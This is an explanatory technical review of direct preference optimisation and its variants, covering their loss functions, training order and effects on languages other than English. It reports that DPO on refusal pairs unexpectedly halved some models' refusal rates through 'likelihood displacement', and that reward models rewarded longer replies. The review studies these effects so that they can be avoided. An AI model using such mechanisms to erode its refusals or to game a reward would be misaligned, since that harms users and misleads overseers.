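# Preference optimisation after instruction tuning: DPO, related methods and their effects across languages

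## The training stages and where preference optimisation fits

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a large language model. Developers take a model that already follows instructions, show it pairs of replies to the same prompt with one marked as better, and adjust it so that it is more likely to produce replies like the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is one of the dominant methods. Most preference data is in English, but the finished models serve people who write in many other languages. Anyone who runs this stage or evaluates the result therefore needs to know how it affects the model in those languages.

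### One question through the stages

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that processes text in short pieces called tokens. An invented Swahili example shows what the network processes at each training stage.

In pretraining, developers train the network on trillions of tokens, mostly from web pages, to predict each token from the ones before it. For example, the text may include the sentence *Maji ya bahari yana chumvi* ("Sea water is salty"). Given *Maji ya bahari yana*, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training slightly raises the probability of *chumvi* ("salt"). The result is a base model, which has learned grammar, vocabulary and many facts but does not reliably answer questions. Given *Kwa nini maji ya bahari yana chumvi?* ("Why is sea water salty?"), it may continue with a second question, as a page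 of school exercises would.

Some developers add continued pretraining, which is the same prediction task on more text of a chosen kind. For example, a team that wanted a stronger Swahili model would use Swahili books and news.

Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), pairs the question with a written reply, such as *Kwa sababu mito hubeba madini hadi baharini* ("Because rivers carry minerals to the sea"). Training raises the probability of the reply's tokens, given the question. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the model learns to answer questions because the data now pairs them with replies.

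Preference optimisation adds a bad example to the good one. Each preference pair consists of a prompt and two replies, one chosen and one rejected. The reply about rivers could be the chosen one, and *Kwa sababu samaki hutoa chumvi* ("Because fish give off salt") the rejected one. DPO trains the model, called the policy, by raising the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. It measures the change against a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. The policy learns whatever distinguishes the two replies, whether or not the developers intended it. If the rejected reply were instead a correct answer in English, the model would learn to reply in Swahili but would learn nothing about the sea.

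In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Much current work uses verifiable rewards, which are scores a program can compute. For example, the Swahili prompt might end with *Jibu kwa sentensi moja* ("Answer in one sentence"), and the program would give 1 for a single sentence and 0 for anything else. An off-topic sentence or one in English would also score 1 unless the developers added further checks. Instruction tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning together make up post-training.

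### Who ranks the replies and who writes them

Human annotators can decide which reply in a pair is better, but developers now often leave this to another language model or to a reward model, a model trained on earlier preferences to score replies. DPO has no reward model in its loss, though developers may use one beforehand to rank the replies. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) ranked replies in seven languages with a reward model built on a multilingual base model but trained on preferences only in English. On a benchmark covering 23 languages, that reward model picked the better reply 88.2 per cent of the time. They argue that DPO needs only a sound ordering of replies within each language, so scores that run higher in one language than in another do little harm.

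The source of the replies also matters. On-policy data consists of replies from the model being trained, and off-policy data consists of replies from any other source. Developers can collect on-policy replies once, before training starts, or keep collecting new ones as the model changes, an approach called online DPO.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO on a fixed off-policy set with online DPO, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. Online DPO raised the score on a test of exact instruction following from 80.2 to 86.1, while the fixed set left it at 80.0. The two runs also used different judges and scoring rules, so the difference in who wrote the training responses may not explain the whole gap.

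### How languages thin out along the way

High-resource languages have plenty of text available for training, and low-resource languages have little. There is no agreed threshold between the two, and a language with plenty of web text can still have almost no preference data.

The inequality between languages starts in pretraining. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) reports that just over 5 per cent of the pretraining text for Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model family, is non-English, spread across more than 30 languages. The paper also describes high-quality preference data as "virtually non-existent in many languages". Human annotation is slow and expensive, and most work on generating preferences by machine has concentrated on English.

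Two open projects, OLMo and Apertus, publish enough detail to follow the shares from stage to stage. OLMo is a series of models from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes its third generation. The main multilingual source in the OLMo data is Aya, a collection of instructions in many languages. Apertus is a Swiss family of models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, designed from the start to cover many languages.

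| Stage | OLMo 3 Instruct | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 99,987 of 2,152,112 prompts from Aya (4.6%) | 957,682 of 3,707,851 text samples in the multilingual category (25.8%) |
| Preference optimisation | 6,523 of 259,922 prompts from Aya (2.5%) | Prompts filtered from the OLMo 3 preference set |
| Reinforcement learning | No multilingual category among 171,950 prompts | 50,000 of 349,300 prompts, translated into 12 languages (14.3%) |

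OLMo 3 contains more non-English material than the Aya counts show, because WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, also includes other languages. For reinforcement learning, however, Ettinger and colleagues kept only the English part of WildChat.

Apertus, by contrast, keeps its multilingual share fairly steady but narrows the range of languages. Its makers pretrained the first version on text in more than 1,000 languages. In the early stages of continued pretraining for version 1.5, two multilingual sources supplied 28.6 per cent of the text tokens, and the multilingual share at instruction tuning is 25.8 per cent. Within that category, a single dataset covering eight languages supplies about two thirds of the data, while the dedicated set for African languages has 7,339 samples, or 0.2 per cent of the whole instruction-tuning mix. At the preference stage, Xu and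 colleagues wrote new replies to the OLMo 3 prompts. Although the project is built around language coverage, it took these prompts from a mostly English pool, probably because few large open alternatives exist.

Multilingual data can be worth keeping in instruction tuning, even for a model meant for English. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, removed it because OLMo 2 was not built for multilingual tasks, and the average score dropped by about half a point. The drop is small, given that three of their runs with identical listed settings differed by almost 0.4 points.

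### From human feedback to DPO

The preference stage grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied RLHF to general instruction following in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). People ranked several replies to each prompt, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained the language model to produce replies that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the tuned model's replies, but the model scored lower than before on some public benchmarks, including French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called such a loss an alignment tax, and reduced it by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. The term now covers any ability a model loses when developers tune it to follow instructions or preferences.

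Instruction tuning can still lower some of a model's abilities. In the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5, instruction tuning on shorter texts cut a score for finding information in very long documents from 54.8 to 8.3. Xu and colleagues added a second round of instruction tuning that included long documents to restore it. A later stage brings about a recovery when it raises an ability that earlier tuning had lowered.

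RLHF is also cumbersome because the traditional version keeps a reward model and another network in memory and generates text throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) how to train directly on preference pairs. DPO quickly became popular because it needs less memory and computation.

In the same year Lai and colleagues took RLHF beyond English with Okapi, a set of models trained on preference data translated from English. Dang and colleagues note that multilingual models without any preference training soon outperformed Okapi. They suspected that the problem was the data rather than the difficulty of applying RLHF to many languages at once, since machine translation leaves artefacts and repeatedly translating the same pairs adds little variety. They built new pairs in 23 languages and used them to train Aya 23 8B, which had instruction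 tuning but no preference training. Their best version, trained with an online reinforcement learning method rather than DPO, had a win rate of 54.4 per cent against the original, meaning that a judge preferred its reply in that share of comparisons. The experiment shows that multilingual preference training can work, but it doesn't show that translation caused Okapi's poor results, because the starting model and the training method had also changed.

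### What open recipes do now

For OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues ran instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they gathered about 367,000 preference prompts and collected replies from 20 models, adding on-policy replies from development versions of OLMo 2. GPT-4o rated each reply for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. They used the reply with the highest average rating as the chosen reply and picked the rejected reply at random from the rest. Reinforcement learning then focused on mathematics and prompts with checkable constraints.

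Ettinger and colleagues keep this order in OLMo 3 but treat the preference stage as a way to add ability, whereas earlier practice treated it mainly as a way to match human preferences. In their simplest setup, the chosen reply comes from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected reply from a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B. They also tested what this contrast contributes for the version of OLMo 3 that reasons at length before answering. Further instruction tuning on the large model's replies alone lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter development model from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same replies, each paired with a weak one, raised it to 72.9, so the model could still learn from a difference in quality after it had stopped gaining from imitation.

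DPO also improved the results of the next stage, reinforcement learning. The average was 71.9 when reinforcement learning came straight after instruction tuning and 74.1 with DPO in between, though each figure comes from a single run.

Xu and colleagues reverse the last two steps in Apertus 1.5, applying DPO after reinforcement learning. The smaller of their two models then goes through one more stage, which aligns it with a published charter of values. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares models before and after post-training, lists released checkpoints for both orders and for a branch of OLMo 3 that goes directly from the base model to reinforcement learning. The order affects how a reported gain from DPO should be interpreted. In OLMo 3, the gain is relative to a model that has just been instruction-tuned. Apertus 1.5 has already been changed by reinforcement learning when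 DPO begins, so a problem that DPO appears to fix may have come from either instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

### Three questions for a multilingual model

The OLMo 3 team evaluated its post-trained models on mathematics, reasoning, coding, instruction following, knowledge, chat, tool use and safety. The evaluation had no category for languages other than English. A team that adopts such a recipe for users in Nairobi or Helsinki has to settle three questions itself.

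Preference optimisation in one language can change a model's replies in another, an effect called cross-lingual transfer. Dang and colleagues found that English preference data alone improved replies in other languages, and that a mixture of five languages produced considerably larger improvements in the languages left out. Zhang and colleagues measured gains of half a point or less in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish after training on seven other European languages. All three have close relatives among those seven, so the result is weaker evidence for a language like Swahili, which has none.

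Preference optimisation may harm some languages, and an average score can hide this. In the same experiments, EuroLLM-9B improved in five of its seven training languages and stayed level in Dutch, but lost 1.3 points in Italian. Preference optimisation may also cause language confusion, where the model replies wholly or partly in a language the user did not ask for. A test that scores only the final answer to an arithmetic problem will miss this.

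There is some reason to think preference optimisation could repair harm from earlier tuning. Xu and colleagues report that scores on long documents improved during both reinforcement learning and DPO, although neither stage trained on long documents. Zhang and colleagues found that instruction tuning on translated data lowered scores in nearly every language, while DPO from the same starting model mostly did not. This shows that DPO caused less loss, not that it repaired any, because the DPO model never went through the instruction tuning. A higher win rate is not enough to show repair either, because a judge may prefer longer or tidier replies from a model whose knowledge has not improved. To demonstrate a recovery, a team has to test one ability in one language at three points in the same model's training: before the earlier tuning, after it, and after preference optimisation.

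## How direct preference optimisation works and what its variants change

DPO trains a model by minimising a loss that depends only on how the model's probabilities for a chosen and a rejected reply have changed. This leaves much uncontrolled, including whether the chosen reply becomes more likely and how the model changes in languages missing from the training data.

### From a reward to a loss

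Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the objective of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model. Write x for a prompt, y for a reply and π(y|x) for the probability that a model gives that reply to that prompt. The policy π should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

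The first term is the average reward r for the policy's replies to prompts in the dataset D. The second term penalises the policy for differing from the reference model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. The setting β controls how strong this penalty is. Without it, the policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring replies, or move towards text on which the reward model is unreliable.

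This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy's probability for each reply is proportional to the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. With β at 0.1, if one reply's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of their probabilities is about 2.7 times what it was under the reference model. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply, so computing it is impractical.

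DPO gets round this by turning the formula about, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that an annotator prefers reply y⁺ to reply y⁻ at σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50 per cent, and a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent. Only the difference between the rewards matters. Both replies answer the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. Fitting the policy to the recorded preferences then means minimising

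$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)\right]$$

In DPO, the quantity β log(π/π_ref), which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward, replaces the reward model. DPO is exactly equivalent to RLHF only if the policy fits the preferences perfectly over all possible replies. A real dataset usually has two replies for each prompt, and the loss constrains the policy's probabilities for only those two.

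In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated the DPO model's summary above a human-written one about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO.

### What an update pushes up and down

Each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction

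$$\beta\;\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^-)-\hat r(x,y^+)\big)\;\big[\nabla\log\pi(y^+|x)-\nabla\log\pi(y^-|x)\big]$$

where r̂ is the implicit reward. The bracket pushes the chosen reply's log-probability up and the rejected reply's down. The factor in front of it is a weight. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round, and it shrinks towards 0 as the chosen reply pulls ahead. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

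Let *a* be the change in the chosen reply's log-probability since the start of training, and *b* the change in the rejected reply's. The loss for one pair is −log σ(β(*a* − *b*)). At the start, the policy and the reference are identical, so *a* and *b* are both 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693.

If β = 0.1 and the chosen reply's log-probability rises by 2 while the rejected reply's falls by 3, the margin is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the loss drops to 0.474. The chosen reply is now 7.4 times as likely as before, and the rejected reply has a twentieth of its earlier probability. The weight on this pair falls from 0.5 to 0.38.

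If instead the log-probability of the chosen reply falls by 4 and that of the rejected reply falls by 9, the difference is still 5, so the margin is still 0.5 and the loss 0.474. But the chosen reply is now about 55 times less likely than it was originally. A reader cannot tell these two cases apart from a training log that records only the loss or the margin.

A reply's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a fall of 4 spread evenly over a 200-token reply lowers each token's probability by only about 2 per cent. It matters more which replies gain the probability that the chosen one has lost.

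### When the chosen reply becomes less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the loss and the chosen replies' average log-probability both fall. Displacement is benign if the probability moves to replies that are just as good, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Razin and colleagues started with a single prompt and one-token replies. The prompts stated an opinion, and the models had to agree or disagree. After a round of instruction tuning, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this ten times for each pair of tokens. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer *No* to *Never*, the probability of *No* fell on average from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and *Yes* was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer *Sure* to *Yes*, the probability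 of *Sure* fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that gained included *No* and *Never*. Pairs with opposite meanings did less harm. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer *Yes* to *No*, *Yes* also lost most of its probability, but to variants such as lower-case *yes*.

This happens because of how a network picks a token. It compares an internal vector representing the text so far with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Training on a pair moves the internal vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. The vectors for *No* and *Never* are similar, and subtraction removes what they share. The remaining direction may have little to do with *No* and may happen to match *Yes*.

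For longer replies, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). It is calculated by summing the model's internal vectors along each reply, taking the inner product of the two sums, and subtracting the squared length of the chosen reply's summed vector. They tested the score by training models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a common English preference dataset, with each set drawn from a different part of the score's range. The probability of the chosen replies fell further in sets with higher scores, while it rose in the set with the lowest scores.

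Pal and colleagues (2024) had earlier linked displacement to pairs whose two replies differ by only a few edits. In the UltraFeedback test, however, edit distance did not predict displacement. UltraFeedback consists of ordinary chat replies, so the result is probably weaker evidence about pairs made by changing a word or two.

The most serious result came from safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two replies to each unsafe prompt from the model being trained, and a judge model marked refusals as better than other replies. The starting models already refused often, so both replies were refusals for more than 70 per cent of the prompts. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. The training aimed only at refusal, so a deliberate trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

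Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Most of these pairs had one refusal and one compliant reply. Training on the full set with an added term that rewards the chosen reply's likelihood also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Razin and colleagues note that displacement is often harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has a good record. Still, a team that builds pairs by sampling one model twice should check how different the two replies are.

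### What each variant changes

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to the DPO loss, and most address one particular fault.

When annotators always prefer the same reply, the Bradley–Terry model can match that 100 per cent preference only with an infinite reward gap, so widening the margin always lowers the DPO loss. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the likely result as a policy that is too weakly constrained and ends up always giving the same reply. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), from Azar and colleagues (2023), instead uses the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target, (*a* − *b* − 1/(2τ))², where τ plays the role of β. With τ at 0.1 the target is 5. Both cases in the worked example have exactly this margin, so IPO stops widening it, but like DPO, it does not penalise the fall in the chosen reply's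 probability. *Preference as Reward* (2023) makes the general point that both losses limit the ratio between the two replies but do not keep the policy as a whole close to the reference. Razin and colleagues also observed displacement under IPO.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) removes the need for pairs (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Its loss uses single replies labelled only as good or bad, for example by a user's thumbs-up. It compares each reply's log-ratio with a reference point *z*, which estimates how far the policy has drifted overall. A good reply with log-ratio *a* contributes 1 − σ(β(*a* − *z*)) to the loss, and a bad reply with log-ratio *b* contributes 1 − σ(β(*z* − *b*)). Because the logistic curve flattens at both ends, replies with log-ratios far above or below *z* have little influence on training. This limits the effect of wrong labels but can also leave difficult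 examples unlearned.

SimPO and ORPO, both from 2024, remove the reference model. DPO normally keeps two models in memory, although a team with a fixed dataset can avoid this by computing the reference probabilities beforehand. SimPO, from Meng and colleagues, compares the average log-probability per token of the two replies and requires the chosen one to lead by a set margin. Averaging stops a reply from gaining an advantage by having more tokens. ORPO, from Hong, Lee and Thorne, adds a preference term to the ordinary instruction-tuning loss, which merges the two stages into one. Neither loss measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, so only settings such as the learning rate and the length of training limit drift.

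The direct remedy for displacement is to add a loss term that falls as the chosen reply becomes more likely, like the loss used in instruction tuning. Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive (DPOP), which adds a penalty only when the chosen reply is less likely than it was under the reference model. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that this penalty becomes large only when the chosen reply's probability is already near zero, and that rejected replies still dominate the training. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) also uses the abbreviation DPOP, but for a different method. Its penalty lowers the probability of the reply that the reference model produces when it always picks the most likely next token.

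The table shows these losses for the worked example. Case A is the intended result (*a* = 2, *b* = −3), and in case B both replies become less likely (*a* = −4, *b* = −9).

| Method | Loss | Fault it addresses | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(β(*a* − *b*)) | Cost and complexity of RLHF | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | (*a* − *b* − 1/(2τ))² | Margin that grows without limit | 0 | 0 |
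| KTO, *z* = 0 | Average of the good and bad replies' terms | Need for paired replies | 0.438 | 0.444 |
| SimPO | DPO-style loss on log-probability per token, with a target margin | Second model in memory; advantage of longer replies | Same as B if the replies have equal length | Same as A if the replies have equal length |
| ORPO | Instruction-tuning loss plus a term comparing the replies' odds | Separate tuning stage; second model in memory | Lower | Higher |
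| DPO with likelihood term, weight α | DPO loss minus α times the chosen reply's log-probability | Displacement | Lower by 6α | Higher by 6α |
| DPO-Positive, penalty weight 5 | −log σ(β(*a* − *b* − 5·max(0, −*a*))) | Displacement | 0.474 | 1.701 |

KTO barely separates the two cases, because the large fall in the bad reply nearly offsets the fall in the good one. DPO-Positive gives case B a higher loss than an untrained model's 0.693. A likelihood term may have a drawback for multilingual work because it brings back imitation of the chosen reply. Zhang and colleagues found that imitating translated replies lowered scores in nearly every language. Some of that drop might return when the chosen replies are weak or translated, though this is an inference rather than a measured result.

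Comparisons between the variants give no stable ranking. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the same instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model with several losses and tested it on GSM8K, a set of English school mathematics problems. The model scored 39.0 before this training, 40.0 after DPO, 36.5 after ORPO and 53.5 after KTO. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, started from a different instruction-tuned model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. KTO scored 38.3, IPO 38.1 and DPO 33.6, compared with 37.7 for further instruction tuning. KTO beat DPO in both studies, but it scored far above instruction tuning alone only in the first.

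Different training settings also complicate comparisons, since KTO works best with a learning rate two to ten times that of DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves conclude that no single loss is best everywhere. These comparisons are in English, but a few researchers have since adapted the DPO loss to noisy multilingual preference pairs.

### Skipping instruction tuning

The derivation assumes a sensible reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used an instruction-tuned model when one was available, and otherwise first trained a reference model on the chosen replies. Later experiments tested the effect of skipping this step.

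Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, tested different ways of dividing a fixed number of training examples between instruction tuning and preference pairs, in more than 1,000 runs on models of up to 8 billion parameters. With fewer than 1,000 examples, instruction tuning alone worked best. With more, the best results came from using mostly preference pairs and some instruction tuning. Applying DPO directly to a base model improved mathematics results only modestly. Using less than 10 per cent of the examples for instruction tuning before DPO improved results on tests such as GSM8K by 15 to 20 per cent.

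They read a sample of 50 replies to find out why. The base model often answered with a single word or phrase, even when the instructions called for worked steps. DPO on 10,000 pairs made it show some steps but did not teach it the required format. A lower β, which weakens the penalty for departing from the reference model, helped slightly. The form of the loss suggests another reason. A base model gives both step-by-step replies in a pair a low probability, and training can widen the ratio between those probabilities without making either reply likely enough for the model to produce.

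Skipping instruction tuning before DPO also harms chat quality. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that models trained this way wrote much longer replies, rambled and invented whole conversations. KTO did not have this effect, and at 13 and 30 billion parameters it worked about as well without instruction tuning as with it. Saeidi and colleagues also tested models without instruction tuning, using MT-Bench, a chat test scored by GPT-4. DPO and IPO scored below a model with instruction tuning alone. KTO matched that model, as did CPO, which uses no reference model and adds a likelihood term to the loss.

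Knowledge scores showed the opposite pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, Saeidi and colleagues measured 63.1 for DPO applied directly to the Mistral-7B base model and 59.9 for DPO applied after instruction tuning. The model with instruction tuning alone scored 60.9, and none of the four preference methods they applied to it raised that score. This is modest evidence that preference optimisation does not routinely restore what a model loses in instruction tuning, though it covers only one base model and English.

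The problem that Raghavendra and colleagues describe could also arise in a single language. A model whose instruction tuning was almost all in English may still behave much like a base model in Swahili. If so, a small amount of Swahili instruction data might help more than additional Swahili preference pairs. This is an inference from their English results.

### Offline and online training

As offline training proceeds, the policy's outputs become less like the fixed set of replies it is trained on. Online methods avoid this by generating new replies throughout training.

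PPO raises the probability of replies that score better than expected. A second network, the value model, estimates the expected score, and a cap on the size of each update keeps training stable. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which Dang and colleagues used in 23 languages, has no value model. It samples several replies to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compares each reply with the average of the whole group, including the reply itself.

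For example, suppose four replies to a mathematics problem receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. In the simplest form of GRPO, each correct reply gets an advantage of 0.5 over the average and each wrong one gets −0.5. In RLOO, the advantages are 0.67 and −0.67. If all four replies are correct, every advantage is zero under both methods and the prompt provides no training signal.

Online DPO generates several replies from the current policy, scores them with a reward model, pairs the best with the worst and applies the ordinary DPO loss (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). It needs a reward model, as PPO does, but no value model.

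Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared these options in one setup. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained separate models for mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and for chat, where a reward model scored the replies. They also ran a semi-online version, in which the copy of the model that generates replies is refreshed only every few updates. In the table, GPT-4o judges both chat tests.

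| Training | Math500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length (%) | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Choosing between DPO and GRPO made little difference, but training on fresh replies helped a lot. Semi-online training captured most of that benefit and is easier to run, because many machines can generate replies in parallel between refreshes of the model that produces them.

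The chat comparison may exaggerate the gap between the offline and online runs. It used only 1,000 prompts, and 32 of its 1,500 updates were enough to cover them all. The offline run could therefore repeat the same pairs up to 47 times, while the online run kept receiving new ones. The mathematics run used about 260,000 problems, and its gap was much smaller.

Online training also caused problems. Replies in the chat runs grew longer because the reward model gave longer replies higher scores. In the mathematics runs, the model's choice of next token became steadily less varied, and replies could suddenly shrink if the reference model stayed fixed throughout. Training on chat alone cut the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Further training on mathematics raised it to 54.7, so a later preference stage reversed the loss in this case, but it did so by training directly on the ability that had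 declined.

Sampling fresh replies during training also appears to reduce displacement. Lanchantin and colleagues added a likelihood term to online and semi-online DPO in mathematics and saw no benefit. They attributed this to the chosen replies' log-probabilities not falling much without it. Displacement can still occur with on-policy replies, however. Razin and colleagues observed it with refusal pairs sampled from the model they trained, though they sampled only once, at the start. Each of their pairs compared two refusals, whereas each mathematics pair compared a correct answer with a wrong one.

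Evidence from multilingual models in 2026 is mixed on whether online DPO works better than offline DPO. The online version did better in Apertus 1.5, though the comparison was not well controlled, while Zhang and colleagues found no improvement over offline training. They also found that DPO helped less when the model learned from other models' replies instead of its own.

The disagreement with Lanchantin and colleagues may be due to the amount of training. Zhang and colleagues made a single pass over the data and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so the policy probably stayed close to the model that had written the replies. Online training may therefore add little when a team trains lightly on the model's own replies. A team that trains for longer should probably generate new replies as the policy changes, provided that its reward model works in every language involved. Online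 training relies more on the reward model, because the policy can keep moving towards replies that the reward model scores too highly. This risk is presumably greater in languages that the reward model handles badly.

### Languages missing from the data

A multilingual model uses the same parameters for all its languages, so an update on an English pair can also change its Swahili, which the loss does not measure. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe β as penalising departures from the reference model on prompts from the preference dataset. They argue that this penalty cannot prevent forgetting when the preference and instruction-tuning datasets differ. They also prove that, for some datasets, DPO followed by instruction tuning never reaches the best balance between the two objectives, however long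 each stage runs.

Fernando and colleagues did not study languages, so applying their argument to languages is an inference, though the formula closely supports it. If the dataset has no Swahili prompts, the loss includes no Swahili probabilities. Suppose a team trains on English pairs and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474. The Swahili replies may have improved, worsened or turned into English ones, and the loss would be the same in each case. The explicit KL penalty in PPO or GRPO has a similar gap, because developers normally compute it on the training prompts. However, it covers the policy's current replies to those prompts, while DPO covers only the two stored replies.

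Raising β gives some indirect protection against drift in Swahili. In the worked example, where the two log-probability changes differ by 5, the weight on the pair is 0.38 at β = 0.1 but only 0.007 at β = 1. At β = 1, training nearly stops once it has separated the English pairs. The model then changes less overall, which probably reduces the drift in Swahili, but β sets no limit on it.

Drift need not be harmful. Zhang and colleagues measured small gains in untrained languages, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a DPO model trained on summaries of Reddit posts still beat its PPO counterpart on news articles. But news summaries are similar to Reddit summaries, so the second result is weak evidence about distant languages.

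Displacement could also affect the language of the reply, even when the data includes that language. If both replies in a pair are in Swahili, their common language largely cancels in the difference between them, much as the shared meaning of *No* and *Never* does. Some of the probability that the chosen reply loses could then go to English replies. This is a conjecture, because Razin and colleagues worked only with English data.

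A team can measure drift directly because it already has the reference model. At regular intervals, it can run both models on a fixed set of prompts and good replies in every language it serves, and compare the log-probabilities. A sharp fall in one language would be a reason to stop and read what the model now writes in that language. The team could also add a KL penalty on unlabelled prompts in the missing languages. This would include those languages in the objective without new preference pairs, but it would also limit any improvement that might have carried over from English.

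## Comparing released models before and after post-training, language by language

Measuring recovery requires a score for each language from before any tuning. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested released models on grammar before and after post-training. In Hebrew, Google's Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.2 to 84.3 per cent, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 88.1 to 85.9. Gemma therefore has far more Hebrew to recover, 7.9 points against Llama's 2.2, although the two post-trained models score about the same.

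This would not have shown up in English scores, since the same Gemma model lost only 3.0 points in English. Before training, a team should therefore record the model's scores in each language, or at least keep the starting checkpoint.

### Reading probabilities and reading answers

A tester can score a model by its probabilities or by what it writes. One way to use probabilities is to compare a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one grammatical point. For example, *Maji ya bahari yana chumvi* ("Sea water is salty") is correct Swahili, but changing *yana* to *ina* makes it ungrammatical, because *maji* ("water") needs a verb that begins with *ya-*. The tester calculates the probability of each sentence and counts the item as correct if the grammatical one is more probable. This works equally well on a base model because the model doesn't have to write anything.

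Alternatively, the tester can ask the model which sentence is correct and read its reply. To score well, the model also has to understand the question and answer in the required form. Base models are bad at this, so post-training can raise the score even if the model's grasp of Swahili grammar stays the same.

Multiple-choice tests fall in between. Testers often compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, which stops the model from rambling or refusing. The model still has to match the right answer to its letter, which partly depends on how well it follows the format.

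### Grammar in 101 languages

Chen and Jumelet used the *MultiBLiMP 1.0* set of minimal pairs, which Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) built from grammatically annotated sentences. A program finds a verb that agrees with its subject and replaces it with a form in the wrong number, person or gender. It first checks how strictly the language requires agreement. In Turkish, for instance, a plural subject usually takes a singular verb, so making the verb singular would not create an error.

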